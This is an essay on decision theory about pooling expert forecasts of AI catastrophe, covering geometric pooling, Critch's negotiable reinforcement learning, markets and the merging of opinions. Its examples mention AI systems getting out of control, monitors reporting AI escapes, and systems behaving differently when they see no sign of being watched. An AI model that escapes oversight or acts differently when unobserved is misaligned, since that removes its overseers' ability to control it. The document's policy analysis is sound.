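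The shared likelihood matters. If Ben thought incidents were equally common in safe and dangerous development, his odds wouldn't move, and the odds from geometrically pooling the new forecasts would rise by a factor of about 1.7 instead of 3. The planner could no longer check this against her own update, since she would have two likelihood ratios and no agreed way to choose between them.

### Dietrich's theorem

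Dietrich extends the argument from beliefs to whole preferences. He assumes the static and dynamic rationality described in the first section, with everyone learning the same thing, and adds two modest requirements. The group's preferences must depend continuously on the members' preferences, and when all members have the same probabilities, the group must be indifferent between two acts if every member is. The only rules that meet these conditions combine utilities linearly, as in Harsanyi's theorem, and probabilities geometrically.

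The geometric part follows from how ratios of probabilities behave. Suppose everyone learns that the true state is either r or s. Bayesian updating doesn't change the ratio between anyone's probabilities for r and s, so it mustn't change the group's ratio either. After the update, these ratios fully determine the members' beliefs, so the group's ratio can depend only on the members' ratios. Now add a third state, t. For the group and for each member, the ratio of r to t is the ratio of r to s times the ratio of s to t. The function that turns members' ratios into the group's ratio must therefore turn products into products. A continuous function that does this raises each member's ratio to some fixed power and multiplies the results, which is the geometric pool. The powers sum to one because the group must adopt any probabilities that all its members share.

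With only two states there is no third ratio, and Dietrich notes that the theorem fails. It can still apply to Ann and Ben, because their case needs four states. People in his framework learn by ruling out states, so a model of the incident needs one state for each combination of H being true or false and an incident happening or not.

The planner should ask for more than a forecast of H. Suppose, in the same set-up, that only Ann hears about the incident. If the planner pools Ann's 42.9% with Ben's 1% geometrically, she gets 8.0%, which reflects only part of what Ann has learned. If she instead pools their probabilities for all four states, Ann's zeros for the states without an incident remove those states from the pool, and she gets 13.1%, the same as if everyone had heard. Dietrich proves that his result extends to this kind of private learning as long as everyone's beliefs have some weight.

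Dietrich's rule gives up some agreement among advisers so that it can update consistently. It requires the planner to follow their unanimous preference only when they assign the same probability to every event. She may therefore reject the 10% shared by the two experts on misuse and loss of control, since their other probabilities differ. Restricted Pareto protects this kind of agreement, but Dietrich conjectures that no reasonable rule can satisfy it and also update by Bayes' rule, unless the rule takes all its beliefs from one person.

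He concedes that the linear pool has one practical advantage. Splitting a state into finer ones doesn't change the pooled probabilities if the members' own probabilities stay the same. But he doubts they would, because people who start to think about new possibilities often revise their old probabilities too.

### Should an incident change the advisers' weights?

In *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, Yang (2024) argues that the order of pooling and updating should sometimes matter. In his thought experiment, two experts advise on a disease. Alice gives a 90% chance to no outbreak and 10% to a mild one. Bob is certain of a severe outbreak. Both then learn that there is an outbreak. Alice is now certain it is mild, and Bob is still certain it is severe.

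Someone who meets them only at this point, and considers them equally credible, would give each outcome 50%. But someone who heard their original forecasts knows that Alice gave an outbreak only a 10% chance while Bob was sure of one, and so has good reason to trust Bob more. Pooling the priors linearly and then updating gives a severe outbreak a probability of 91%. The two procedures give different answers because they use different information. Elkin and Pettigrew make the same point about two racegoers, one of whom thought it likely that a horse had won yesterday's race. Once both read that it did, the one who thought it likely has the better track record.

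Yang would therefore drop the requirement that the order not matter, except when the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of every state that the evidence rules out. In that case they also agreed on how probable the evidence was, so no one can tell from it who predicted better. He proves that if a planner respects certain kinds of agreement among her experts and obeys Savage's sure-thing principle (that a choice between two acts shouldn't depend on states where they have the same outcome), she meets this weaker requirement if and only if she uses a linear pool. If the order must never matter, her only option is dictatorship, which means adopting one expert's probabilities. Dietrich avoids that result because he assumes a much weaker agreement condition.

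The outbreak example is extreme. There is no state that both Alice and Bob consider possible, so their geometric pool doesn't exist, and Dietrich's theorem excludes such cases. But the argument about credibility doesn't depend on zero probabilities. It also applies to Ann and Ben, though less strongly, since Ann gave the incident 28% and Ben gave it 20.4%.

I think the dispute turns largely on what the weights are for.

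If an adviser's weight is the planner's probability that the adviser is the better guide, the planner should change it whenever one adviser predicts better than the other. But if the weight reflects the adviser's standing, such as the share of the public she represents, a correct prediction is no reason to increase it unless the stakeholders agreed in advance to a bargain that does so.

A planner who takes the first view can use the linear pool and still be Bayesian. She pools the priors once, then updates that single probability herself. Her trouble with the contingency plan arose because she went back to Ann and Ben and averaged their updated forecasts with the old weights. To use new forecasts, she has to keep a record of what each adviser expected, because their current beliefs no longer show it. After the incident, for example, both Ann and Ben give E a probability of one.

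The changing weights also explain the oddity about the two laboratories. After the first accident, Ann's weight rises from 0.5 to 0.95, because she gave it a 20% chance and Ben gave it 1%. The planner now mostly believes Ann, so the planner's own probability of a second accident rises. This is sensible if one successful forecast shows that Ann understands laboratories in general, but less so if the planner also applies the new weight to her views on unrelated subjects.

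### Medians, markets and track records

Forecasting panels often publish a median instead of either average. For a single yes-or-no question and an odd number of forecasters, the median passes the updating test when everyone accepts the same likelihood ratio. An incident that triples everyone's odds leaves the same person in the middle, so the median odds triple too. With an even number, panels usually take the midpoint of the two middle forecasts, which brings back the linear pool's problem. For Ann and Ben, the median is the same as the linear average, 10.5%.

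A median also limits the effect of one wild forecast. Yang discusses a rule of this kind, in which a decision maker with three experts ignores the most optimistic and most pessimistic valuations of an act. But a planner who uses a median learns nothing from how extreme the outer forecasts are. If two members of a panel of five moved from 20% to 60% while the other three stayed near 1%, the median wouldn't change.

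Medians of related questions may not fit together either. Suppose three experts give misuse and loss of control these probabilities of causing a catastrophe:

| | Misuse | Loss of control | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| Second expert | 1% | 10% | 11% |
| Third expert | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 11% |

A reader who added up the medians for the two causes would get 2%, while the median for catastrophe as a whole is 11%.

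A betting market produces an average without anyone choosing a formula. Pennock and Wellman (1997), in *Representing Aggregate Belief through the Competitive Equilibrium of a Securities Market*, study traders who buy and sell a security that pays $1 if an event happens. Each trader buys more the further the price falls below her own probability, up to a limit set by her aversion to risk. If that aversion doesn't vary with wealth, the equilibrium price is exactly the geometric pool, with more weight on the less risk-averse traders. If Ann and Ben were equally risk-averse, the security for H would trade at 4.8 cents. However, the model assumes that a dollar is worth the same to a trader whether or not the event happens, which is a poor assumption for a catastrophe that might kill her or prevent anyone from paying out.

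Panels can also give more weight to forecasters with better records. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecasts and what happened, and Raiffa's formula is another way to reward accuracy. Nobody has a record of forecasting existential catastrophes, though, so the weights have to come from questions that resolve sooner. Ben could accept that Ann is better at forecasting incidents and still deny that this makes her better at forecasting H.

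### Extremising

Averages of varied opinions tend to be close to 50%, and Elkin and Pettigrew note that some researchers therefore recommend extremising, or pushing the average towards 0% or 100%. They also describe a doctor who is 97% confident about a dose and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Any ordinary average would lower the first doctor's confidence, but the colleague's agreement should arguably raise it, as extremising can.

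Suppose two forecasters share a prior of 50%, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and each privately sees a different piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of three. Both now forecast 75%, so any average of their forecasts is also 75%. Someone who had seen both pieces, and knew that they were independent given the truth, would have odds of 9 to 1, or 90%. The planner can reach this figure by squaring the average odds of 3 to 1. If the forecasters had seen the same piece of evidence, she should use the average unchanged. If their evidence partly overlapped, she should raise the odds to a power between one and two.

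In practice, forecasters estimate the power from past questions. The forum post *Aggregating forecasts* describes a method that takes the geometric mean of the odds and then extremises it by a fitted factor. The values that gave the best Brier scores ranged from 1.161 to 3.921. The choice of factor within that range can greatly change a small probability. If the planner used these factors as powers on Ann and Ben's pooled odds, her probability of H would be 3.0% with the smallest factor and less than 1 in 100,000 with the largest.

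Pushing the average away from 50% can even move it in the wrong direction. The two analysts from the first section, who shared a prior of 1%, both forecast 2.9%, although their combined evidence supports 8.3%. Squaring their odds gives 0.09%, because it counts a forecast of 2.9% as strong evidence against H, when the rise from 1% reflects evidence for H. The planner should instead push the average away from the analysts' shared prior, which for a rare disaster is usually far below 50%.

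Ann and Ben have no shared prior from which the planner could move their average away. They have exchanged everything they know, so neither holds evidence that the average leaves out. If the planner squared their pooled odds anyway, she would put H at 0.25%, making her more confident than Ben that development is safe, even though Ann says 20%. She would also overreact to public events. The warning incident would multiply her odds by nine instead of three, as if Ann and Ben had each seen a different incident.

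Many real disagreements mix different priors with private information, and the planner needs to separate the two. She can ask each forecaster what they believed before their private evidence arrived and how strongly that evidence moved them. Suppose Ann starts at 20% and Ben at 1%, and each privately learns of a different incident that, like E, triples the odds. Their new forecasts are 42.9% and 2.9%. The geometric pool of those is 13.1%, which counts the two incidents as one. Squaring the pooled odds gives an even worse answer, 2.2%. The planner can count both incidents by pooling the priors, which gives 4.8%, and then tripling the odds once for each incident, which gives 31.1%.

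## Agreements that shift influence to whoever predicted better

The planner has so far given up part of the ex ante Pareto principle to hold a single probability of H. She could instead keep the whole principle and let Ann and Ben each judge policies by their own probability. To do that consistently over time, they have to agree today on a plan that covers everything she might later observe. Under such a plan, influence over her decisions generally has to shift towards whoever gave the higher probability to what happened.

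### Why the weights have to move

Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proved this for two parties, such as two countries, who build a machine to act for both. The parties choose the machine's policy in advance. A policy is a rule for what the machine does after any sequence of observations and actions. The parties may disagree about how the world works and about what they want. Each knows what the other believes, and neither wants to change their own beliefs as a result. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy looks better to both.

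The machine can choose between policies at random before it starts, so any mixture of two policies is also available. It follows that every Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂]

for some weights w₁ and w₂ that aren't negative and sum to one. Here E₁[U₁] is the first party's expected utility by her own probabilities. That expectation is a sum over everything the machine might observe, with each observation o contributing P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o]. What the machine does after observing o affects only the terms for o, so at that point it must maximise

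w₁P₁(o)E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o)E₂[U₂ | o]

Each party's weight is her original weight multiplied by the probability she gave to what the machine has observed. If both parties hold the same beliefs, the two probabilities are equal and cancel, leaving the fixed weights of Harsanyi's theorem.

The probabilities also depend on the machine's actions. If the planner adopts a safeguard and no incident follows, she has to compare the probabilities Ann and Ben gave to that outcome assuming the safeguard was in place. Otherwise Ann would lose influence whenever a safeguard she had asked for worked.

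This result is compatible with Mongin's impossibility theorem. Critch shows that the machine acts as if a hidden coin toss had settled both whose beliefs are true and whose utility it ought to serve. It uses the weights as its initial probabilities for the toss and updates them by Bayes' rule. The value of an outcome therefore depends on an unknown state, the result of the toss, and Mongin's impossibility no longer holds when values can vary freely with the state. This creates an odd link between facts and values, which Critch himself calls a fiction.

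To show why both parties would agree to this, he gives the example of a robot that divides a cake between its two owners. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and the other is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot gives the whole cake to whoever was right, each owner expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from an even split. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out this plan, because the colour doesn't affect how much either owner likes cake. With equal weights, it would always cut the cake in half.

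### What Ann and Ben stake

Suppose Ann and Ben start with equal weights. Ann gave the warning incident a probability of 28% and Ben gave it 20.4%, so Ann's share of the weight rises to 0.579 if it happens and falls to 0.475 if it doesn't. The weights change as they do under Raiffa's formula for the linear pool, but here they determine whose interests the planner serves as well as whose forecast she trusts.

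To see why both might accept this, suppose the planner will appoint the head of a new AI regulator at the end of the period. Ann and Ben each have a candidate. Each values their own candidate at 10 and the other's at 0, whether or not H is true. Without an agreement they would toss a coin, so each expects 5.

Ann and Ben could agree on a different plan. If an incident happens, the planner appoints Ann's candidate. If none happens, the planner rolls a die and appoints Ann's candidate on a one or a two, and Ben's otherwise. Ann then expects 0.28 × 10 + 0.72 × 10/3 = 5.2, and Ben expects 0.796 × 20/3 = 5.3. Both prefer this to the coin toss. Ben gives up his chance if an incident happens, which he considers unlikely, in exchange for better odds if none does.

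One of them will regret the agreement. After an incident, Ben is certain to lose the appointment, whereas a coin toss would have given him an even chance. He can see the incident as bad luck rather than proof that his forecast was wrong, because he had put its chance at about one in five and still thinks H is only 2.9% likely. After a quiet period, Ann would rather have had the coin toss. She had expected a quiet period too, but Ben had been surer of it, so her candidate's chance has dropped to a third.

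Equal starting weights wouldn't have produced this plan. They would give Ben's candidate the job after every quiet period, so Ann would expect only 2.8 and would insist on the coin toss. She needs a starting weight of about 0.525. At that weight, the planner is indifferent between the candidates after a quiet period, and the theorem doesn't specify the die roll. A Pareto-optimal plan can leave someone worse off than having no agreement, and the weights don't always determine a single plan. Critch lists both problems among the limits of his result.

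The stakes grow if the agreement runs for several periods. Suppose the likelihoods of an incident if H is true and if H is false stay the same in each new period, and that incidents in different periods are independent given whether H is true.

| What happens | Ann's probability | Ben's probability | Ann's share | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An incident in the first period | 28% | 20.4% | 0.579 | 0.421 |
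| Incidents in the first two periods | 10.4% | 4.3% | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| Incidents in the first three periods | 5.0% | 1.0% | 0.831 | 0.169 |
| No incident in ten periods | 8.6% | 10.6% | 0.447 | 0.553 |

Ann's share can't go above 0.952 however many incidents follow, because they can at most prove H, and her prior for H was 20 times Ben's. Her share can't go below 0.447 even if no more incidents occur, because Ben's prior for not-H was only slightly higher than hers.

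A confident sceptic therefore stands to lose much more influence under the agreement than his opponent does. Suppose one person gave H a probability of 20% and the other gave it 0.12%, as the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did for existential catastrophe. If they started with equal weights, the sceptic's share could fall to 0.6%, while the other person's couldn't fall below 44%. The sceptic accepts these terms only because he thinks he will almost certainly not lose that influence.

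### A simulated agent with two principals

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) tested the theorem on a simulated agent that moved around a small grid on behalf of two principals. The first principal wanted the agent to reach goal 1 and believed every move would succeed. The second wanted it to reach goal 2 and believed the ground was icy, so that each move would fail with probability 0.2.

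In a world where moves always succeeded, the agent set off towards goal 2. After eight successful moves, it turned and went to goal 1. The first principal had given those eight successes a probability of one, and the second had given them 0.8⁸, or about 0.17. The first principal's weight had therefore grown sixfold relative to the second's. In an icy world, the agent's first move failed. The first principal had considered that impossible, so her weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

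Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing principal would expect from the rest of each run. In the world without ice, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. They ran this test because a party in her position may be tempted to end the cooperation. But the principals were only pairs of beliefs and goals in a program, so the experiment couldn't show whether real people would keep cooperating.

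### Markets move wealth in the same way

Financial markets can produce the same shift without a planner. Suppose Ann and Ben have $100 each and can buy two securities, one that pays if an incident happens and one that pays if none does. *The Market Organism* (Blume and Easley, 2006) models traders with logarithmic utility, which means a 10% loss of wealth hurts a rich trader as much as a poor one. These traders split their money between the securities in proportion to their probabilities, so Ann puts $28 into the incident security and Ben puts in $20.40. If the incident happens, that security pays out the whole $200. Ann gets $115.70, or 57.9% of the total, which matches her share under the agreement.

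Repeated trading of this kind can ruin people who forecast badly. Sandroni's *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?* (2000) showed that inaccurate forecasters eventually drop out of the market if everyone discounts the future at the same rate and chooses how much to save. Blume and Easley's *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (2006) extended the result to every Pareto-optimal allocation in their model. A trader's survival there depends only on her beliefs and patience, not on her attitude to risk.

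The reason is easiest to see when events are independent draws and each trader has a fixed belief about the odds. Over an infinite future, each trader then assigns zero probability to the sequences of events the others expect. Blume and Easley (2007) explain in *Market Competition and Selection* that each is therefore willing to sell everything she would own in those sequences to buy more in the ones she expects. If only one trader has the odds right, only she has any wealth left in the sequence that occurs.

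Ann and Ben would both survive in such a market, because each gives some probability to both H and not-H and updates by Bayes' rule. This is consistent with the limits given above for their shares. If all traders were equally patient, one who ignored the evidence, or who had ruled out the truth from the start, would not survive alongside them.

The result also requires complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event, and total resources that stay within fixed bounds. Without complete markets, the better forecaster can be the one driven out of the market. Blume and Easley describe a case in which optimists push the price of an asset so high that traders with correct beliefs choose to spend now and save little. Patience also matters, because a patient trader can outlast a less patient one who forecasts better.

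Selection can remove useful forecasts even when it works. If Ann's forecasts are too high and Ben's are too low, their average may be closer to the truth than either, but a market that bankrupts one of them loses that average. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* shows that traders can avoid this loss by adjusting their own beliefs towards the market price. Prices can then become more accurate than the best individual trader.

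### The case for limiting the stakes

Blume, Cogley and colleagues find the usual argument for free trade less compelling when people want to trade because their beliefs differ (*A case for incomplete markets*, 2018). In their 2015 working paper of the same title, they prove that if two people disagree about the probabilities, an allocation that is Pareto optimal by their own beliefs can't be Pareto optimal by the true probabilities, whatever those are. The only exception is an allocation that leaves one of them with nothing.

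In a simulation, two groups have incomes that swing between one third and two thirds of total output. Good and bad years are equally likely. One group knows this, while the other thinks it has a 55% chance of a bad year. With complete markets, the mistaken group's average consumption falls from 49% of output to 43% over 100 periods, and its debts grow to about three years' income. Judged by the true probabilities, the group is as badly off as if it had permanently lost 6.45% of its consumption. The group blames its losses on bad luck and still expects to own almost everything in the end.

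Blume and colleagues compare complete markets with three restrictions: a limit on borrowing, a tax on transactions, and a rule that people may trade only a risk-free bond. They judge each by how the worse-off group does under the least favourable combination of beliefs and true odds, all between 45% and 55%. Every restriction does better than complete markets on this test, and the bond rule is worth as much as a permanent 22.1% rise in consumption. The best borrowing limit is 36% of a year's income. People with shared beliefs would borrow 33% to insure themselves, so the limit leaves room for insurance and very little for betting.

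These results depend on how wrong people are. When everyone's belief is within a percentage point of the truth, complete markets do better than the bond rule. The model also leaves out any effect the restrictions might have on how much people produce, an omission the economists call its most important limitation.

For Ann and Ben, the equivalent of a borrowing limit would be a minimum weight for each person. With a minimum of 0.25, three incidents in a row would leave Ben with a weight of 0.25 instead of 0.169. They might then be able to find another plan that both prefer, judging by their own beliefs, so the minimum gives up part of the Pareto principle. But it also prevents either of them from staking nearly all their influence on a forecast.

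### Could stakeholders in AI policy use such an agreement?

Ann and Ben may be betting with other people's interests. If Ben speaks for patients waiting for new medicines, three incidents cut the weight on those patients' interests from 0.5 to 0.169, although they need the medicines as much as before. Critch accepts that rewarding a good forecaster by serving her values is a little counterintuitive. He replies that this follows from Pareto optimality and isn't an assumption of his, and that parties who refuse it pass up something they both want. That reply will persuade only people who accept the full Pareto principle, which anyone worried about spurious unanimity already has a reason to reject.

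If H leads to extinction without warning, Ann will have been right, but the planner will have no decisions left in which to give her more weight. Influence can shift only after events that people survive, such as E.

Ben could, however, give Ann extra influence in advance. Suppose they are forecasting whether humanity will be extinct by some date, and Ann again says 20% and Ben 1%. If humanity survives, the theorem multiplies Ann's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.99. For their weights to be equal after that date, Ann's must be 0.553 before it. She has the extra influence while it can still affect the outcome, and loses it if the danger passes. The extra influence is modest because Ann also thinks survival is likely.

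A planner who relies on the advisers' stated priors also gives them a reason to exaggerate. After any evidence, the planner calculates the weight on Ann's interests in the case where H is true by multiplying her starting weight, her prior for H, and the likelihood of the evidence under H. If she claims a prior of 40% instead of 20%, she doubles that weight, whatever evidence arrives later. She loses influence in the case where H is false, because the corresponding factor falls from 0.8 to 0.6, but someone who cares mainly about safeguards against H would happily accept that loss.

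Critch lists honest reporting as an unsolved problem and points to the economic literature on designing rules that reward it. Markets partly solve it, since a small trader who buys securities that don't match her beliefs expects to lose money. Ann faces no such loss when she overstates her prior to a committee.

The theorem also assumes that the parties have nothing left to learn from each other. If Ann has seen an unreleased model and Ben hasn't, Ben would do better to find out what she saw than to bet against her. Critch suggests that one party might give up some weight in exchange for the other's information, but leaves the terms for later work.

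Even honest and well-informed parties have to keep to the agreement. Critch's parties can build theirs into a machine, but a government's advisers can leave after the first incident, and a new government can cancel what the last one signed. Ben has the strongest reason to leave when the agreement is due to give Ann more influence. The parties could make leaving harder by staking things that are difficult to take back, such as money held by a third party or a fixed-term appointment. Guaranteeing each party a minimum weight would also help, because a party with less to lose under the agreement has less reason to break it.

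## When common evidence brings forecasts together and when it does not

Ann and Ben would have less need of an agreement about influence if new evidence were going to bring their forecasts together anyway. The first warning incident drove them further apart. A long enough run of evidence would close the gap, provided that six shared learning assumptions hold:

1. Everyone sees the same evidence.
2. Everyone is forecasting the same thing.
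3. Nobody gives zero probability to something that another person considers possible.
4. Everyone agrees on the likelihood of each piece of evidence under each hypothesis.
5. Everyone updates by Bayes' rule.
6. Enough informative evidence arrives before the planner has to decide.

Ann and Ben have met all of these so far, except that one incident is not enough evidence.

### What a run of incidents does

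Suppose an incident like E happens in every period. The incidents are independent given whether H is true, so each one triples the odds on H.

| Incidents so far | Ann | Ben | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 1% | 19 |
| 1 | 42.9% | 2.9% | 40 |
| 2 | 69.2% | 8.3% | 61 |
| 3 | 87.1% | 21.4% | 66 |
| 4 | 95.3% | 45.0% | 50 |
| 5 | 98.4% | 71.1% | 27 |
| 8 | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1 |

Ann's forecast passes 50% after two incidents and Ben's after five. The gap between their forecasts grows until the third incident, so a planner who looked only at the first three might conclude that more evidence would never narrow it.

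The ratio of Ann's odds to Ben's never shrinks and is still 24.75 after the eighth incident. Their forecasts converge only because both are approaching 100%, the highest a probability can go.

### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that such convergence, which statisticians call the merging of opinions, doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, summarizes the theorem this way: all rational and "not too opinionated" agents will agree if they have enough data in common.

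QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a free online lecture, sets out the exact statement. Let P stand for Ann's probabilities and Q for Ben's, covering every infinite sequence of incidents and quiet periods that they might observe. Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, written Q ≪ P, if

P(A) = 0 implies Q(A) = 0, for every event A.

In other words, Ben doesn't consider anything possible that Ann has ruled out. After n observations x₁, …, xₙ, their disagreement is

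dₙ = the largest value, over all events A, of |P(A | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(A | x₁, …, xₙ)|

If Q ≪ P, the theorem implies that dₙ goes to zero with Q-probability one, so Ben is certain that his forecasts and Ann's will merge. If P ≪ Q as well, Ann is also certain of it.

The proof uses the ratio of the probability Ann gave to everything observed so far to the probability Ben gave to it. If their beliefs overlap, this ratio eventually settles at a positive number. But it would keep moving if Ann and Ben went on making very different forecasts, because each new observation would favour one of them. So once the ratio has settled, their forecasts must be nearly the same. For Ann and Ben, the ratio always stays between 0.81 and 20, which is also why Ann's share of influence had an upper and a lower limit in the previous section.

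The theorem can hold for only one of the two people. Suppose Ben gave H a probability of zero. Ann allows for everything that Ben considers possible, so Ben is sure that their forecasts will merge. But he has ruled out a future in which 60% of periods bring an incident forever. Ann gives that future a probability of 20%, and if it arrives, she will become certain of H while Ben stays at zero. A tiny but positive prior avoids this problem. Someone who started at one in a million would pass 50% after thirteen incidents in a row.

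Overlap is also hard to check because it concerns infinite sequences. Suppose one forecaster is certain that incidents occur in 30% of periods, and another is certain that the figure is 75%. Both give a positive probability to every finite record of incidents, but each rules out the long-run share that the other expects, and their forecasts for the next period stay 45 points apart however much evidence arrives. *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time* argues that theories of learning therefore need "genuine, substantive restrictions on beliefs". Pivato's concordance, which the next section uses, is a mild restriction of this sort. It requires, roughly, that there are some possibilities everyone takes seriously.

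Vovk (2023), in *Convergence of opinions*, proves without assuming overlap in advance that either two forecasters' predictions converge or at least one of the forecasters is discredited. Here, a forecaster is discredited if someone betting at that forecaster's odds could grow rich without limit. The pair who are certain of 30% and 75% would never converge, but anyone who compared their forecasts with outcomes would eventually find out that at least one of them was wrong.

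### A limit without a deadline

The planner can't use a theorem about infinite sequences to work out when her advisers will agree. Even if H is true, the chance of eight incidents in a row is only 1.7%. More typically, 60% of periods bring an incident that triples the odds, and the other 40% are quiet and halve them. The odds then grow by a factor of about 1.47 per period, so it takes about 23 periods to match the evidence from eight straight incidents. If a period is a year, a planner who waits for agreement will wait more than two decades.

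If H is false, Ann's forecast typically takes about ten periods to fall to 1%, by which time Ben's has fallen to 0.04%. This gap is less than one percentage point, but it can matter a great deal when the potential loss is extreme. A safeguard that costs a thousandth of the loss it prevents is worth buying only if the forecast is above 0.1%, so Ann would buy it and Ben would not.

Ann doesn't expect to agree with Ben soon. She expects her next forecast to average 20%, the same as her current one, as Bayes' rule requires. She expects Ben's to average only 1.2%, so she expects the gap between them to shrink from 19 percentage points to 18.8. In other cases the expected gap can grow. QuantEcon gives an example in which both people expect the first observation to move them further apart.

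The lecture also simulates two people who watch a coin of unknown bias. One initially expects heads 11% of the time and the other 89%, while the true rate is 65%. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next toss are only about one point apart, but dₙ is still 0.23, so they differ by 23 points on some later event. In a second simulation, with 80 coins whose biases are drawn from the sceptic's prior, dₙ is still 0.30 or more for about a third of the coins after 2,000 tosses. Merging is slowest for coins that land heads fewer than four times in a thousand, because the person who expects many heads needs a very long record to accept that heads are so rare.

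Forecasts of the near future can also merge even when forecasts of the distant future never do. Lehrer and Smorodinsky (1996), in *Compatible Measures and Merging*, give a necessary and sufficient condition for this weaker kind of agreement. A planner whose advisers agree about next year's incidents therefore can't assume that they will come to agree about the end of the century.

### Sharing the evidence and the question

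The same report can be stronger evidence for one person than for another if they trust it differently. Suppose Ben thinks that a period without an incident has a 20% chance of producing a false report of one. A report then has a probability of 0.68 if H is true and 0.36 if H is false, so its likelihood ratio for him is 1.9 instead of 3. He moves to 1.9%, while Ann, who trusts the report, moves to 42.9%. If an independent investigation confirmed the incident, the likelihood ratio would be 3 for both of them.

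They also need to mean the same thing by H. If Ann means that developers will repeatedly lose control of their systems, and Ben means that humanity will go extinct, a long run of incidents could take her forecast close to 100% and leave his near 1%, and both could be right. More evidence wouldn't bring their forecasts together, but defining H might show that they hardly disagree.

### Two readings of the same incident

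The assumption most likely to fail in an argument about AI is that people agree on the likelihoods. After an incident like E, Ann may focus on the AI system getting out of control, while Ben may focus on its developers stopping it.

If Ben thinks incidents are equally likely whether or not H is true, his likelihood ratio is one, and he stays at 1% however many incidents occur. If he instead reads an incident as a sign that oversight is working, and so thinks it is three times as likely when H is false as when H is true, his ratio is one third.

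| | Ann (ratio 3) | Ben (ratio 3) | Ben (ratio 1) | Ben (ratio 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any incident | 20% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| After one incident | 42.9% | 2.9% | 1% | 0.3% |
| After eight incidents | 99.9% | 98.5% | 1% | about 1 in 650,000 |

With a ratio of one third, every incident moves Ann and Ben in opposite directions, and both are updating correctly by their own lights.

This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Suppose Ben swaps Ann's likelihoods, giving an incident a probability of 0.2 if H is true and 0.6 if it is false. After eight incidents, Ann is almost sure that H is true and Ben is almost sure that it is false, so both put the chance of another incident at about 60%. Their forecasts of what they will observe have merged, as the theorem guarantees, but they still disagree about whether H is true, and the licence depends on that.

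Counting more incidents cannot settle this dispute, because both readings now predict the same count. Ann and Ben would need evidence whose likelihoods they agree on. They might agree, for example, that if H is true, an audit is much more likely to find that the developers stopped the system by luck. If they agree on these likelihoods before the audit, neither can reinterpret an unwelcome result afterwards.

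### Small doubts about what the signals mean

People who roughly agree on the likelihoods may still be slightly unsure of them. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that even very small doubts of this kind can keep two people's beliefs from ever converging.

Their main example can be applied to Ann and Ben with invented numbers. Ann expects incidents in 60% of periods if H is true and 20% if it is false. Ben expects 62% and 22%. Each is 99% sure that the long-run share of periods with incidents will fall within half a percentage point of the figure they expect. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the share could take any value, whether or not H is true.

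Suppose the share turns out to be exactly 60%. Ann sees what she expected under H and becomes 99.96% sure of H. Ben sees a share that fits neither of his figures, so he concludes that incidents carry no information about H and goes back to 1%. If the share had been 62%, Ben would have become convinced and Ann would have gone back to 20%. So before they see any evidence, each is almost certain that they will learn the truth and that the other won't.

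Acemoglu and colleagues prove that for any standard model, in which people know the likelihoods exactly, there are arbitrarily small doubts about those likelihoods that leave both people nearly certain they will disagree substantially in the long run. Not all small doubts have this effect. In one family of cases, it depends on how fast the probability each person gives to a share falls as that share moves away from the one they expect. If it falls as fast as a normal curve, small doubts cause little disagreement, because Ben would still find 60% far more likely under H than under its rival. If it falls more slowly, following a power law, the disagreement can persist.

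More incidents could make someone less sure of danger. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this idea with the example of inspectors looking for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at three sites would look like proof, but residue at every site in the country would make the inspectors suspect their instruments. Similarly, if a monitoring system reported an AI escape every day and nobody could find any damage, Ann might reasonably start to doubt the system.

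The result weakens the argument that rational people with enough shared experience must end up with the same beliefs, but it is less of a practical worry for the planner. Ann and Ben would need thousands of periods to tell a share of 60% from one of 62%, and Acemoglu and colleagues also prove that when the doubts are small enough, people's beliefs stay close together for a long time before they separate. When there are only a handful of incidents, a plain dispute over whether the ratio is three or one third is a much bigger problem.

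### Evidence that arrives late, and possibilities nobody considered

A dangerous course of development might look safe until late. Suppose three quarters of each adviser's probability for H belongs to a version in which incidents are no more common than in safe development until AI systems become far more capable. Until then, nothing Ann and Ben observe can distinguish this version from safe development. If incidents stay as rare as expected under safe development, the evidence gradually rules out the other version of H, in which incidents give early warning. Ann's forecast then settles at 15.8% and Ben's at 0.8%.

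Blackwell and Dubins' theorem still applies, because the late phase is part of the sequence and the forecasts would merge once it had begun. But a licence is meant to prevent harm before then. Ann and Ben could make progress sooner by looking for a test whose expected results already differ between the two hypotheses, such as how a system behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching.

Shared evidence can't settle a disagreement between two hypotheses that predict it equally well. In a reader's comment on *Understanding the merging of opinions*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, someone tosses a coin out of sight and keeps reporting heads. The coin may always land heads, or it may be fair and the reporter may mention only the heads. Alice starts with 40% on the first explanation and 20% on the second, and Bob has those figures reversed. Both put the remaining 40% on a fair coin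 with honest reports, which the run of heads soon rules out. However long the reports continue, Alice ends up two-thirds sure that the coin always lands heads, and Bob one-third sure. The same problem arises with a laboratory that never reports an incident, since it may have had none or may be keeping quiet about them. Inspectors could find out which is true, but a longer period without reports wouldn't help.

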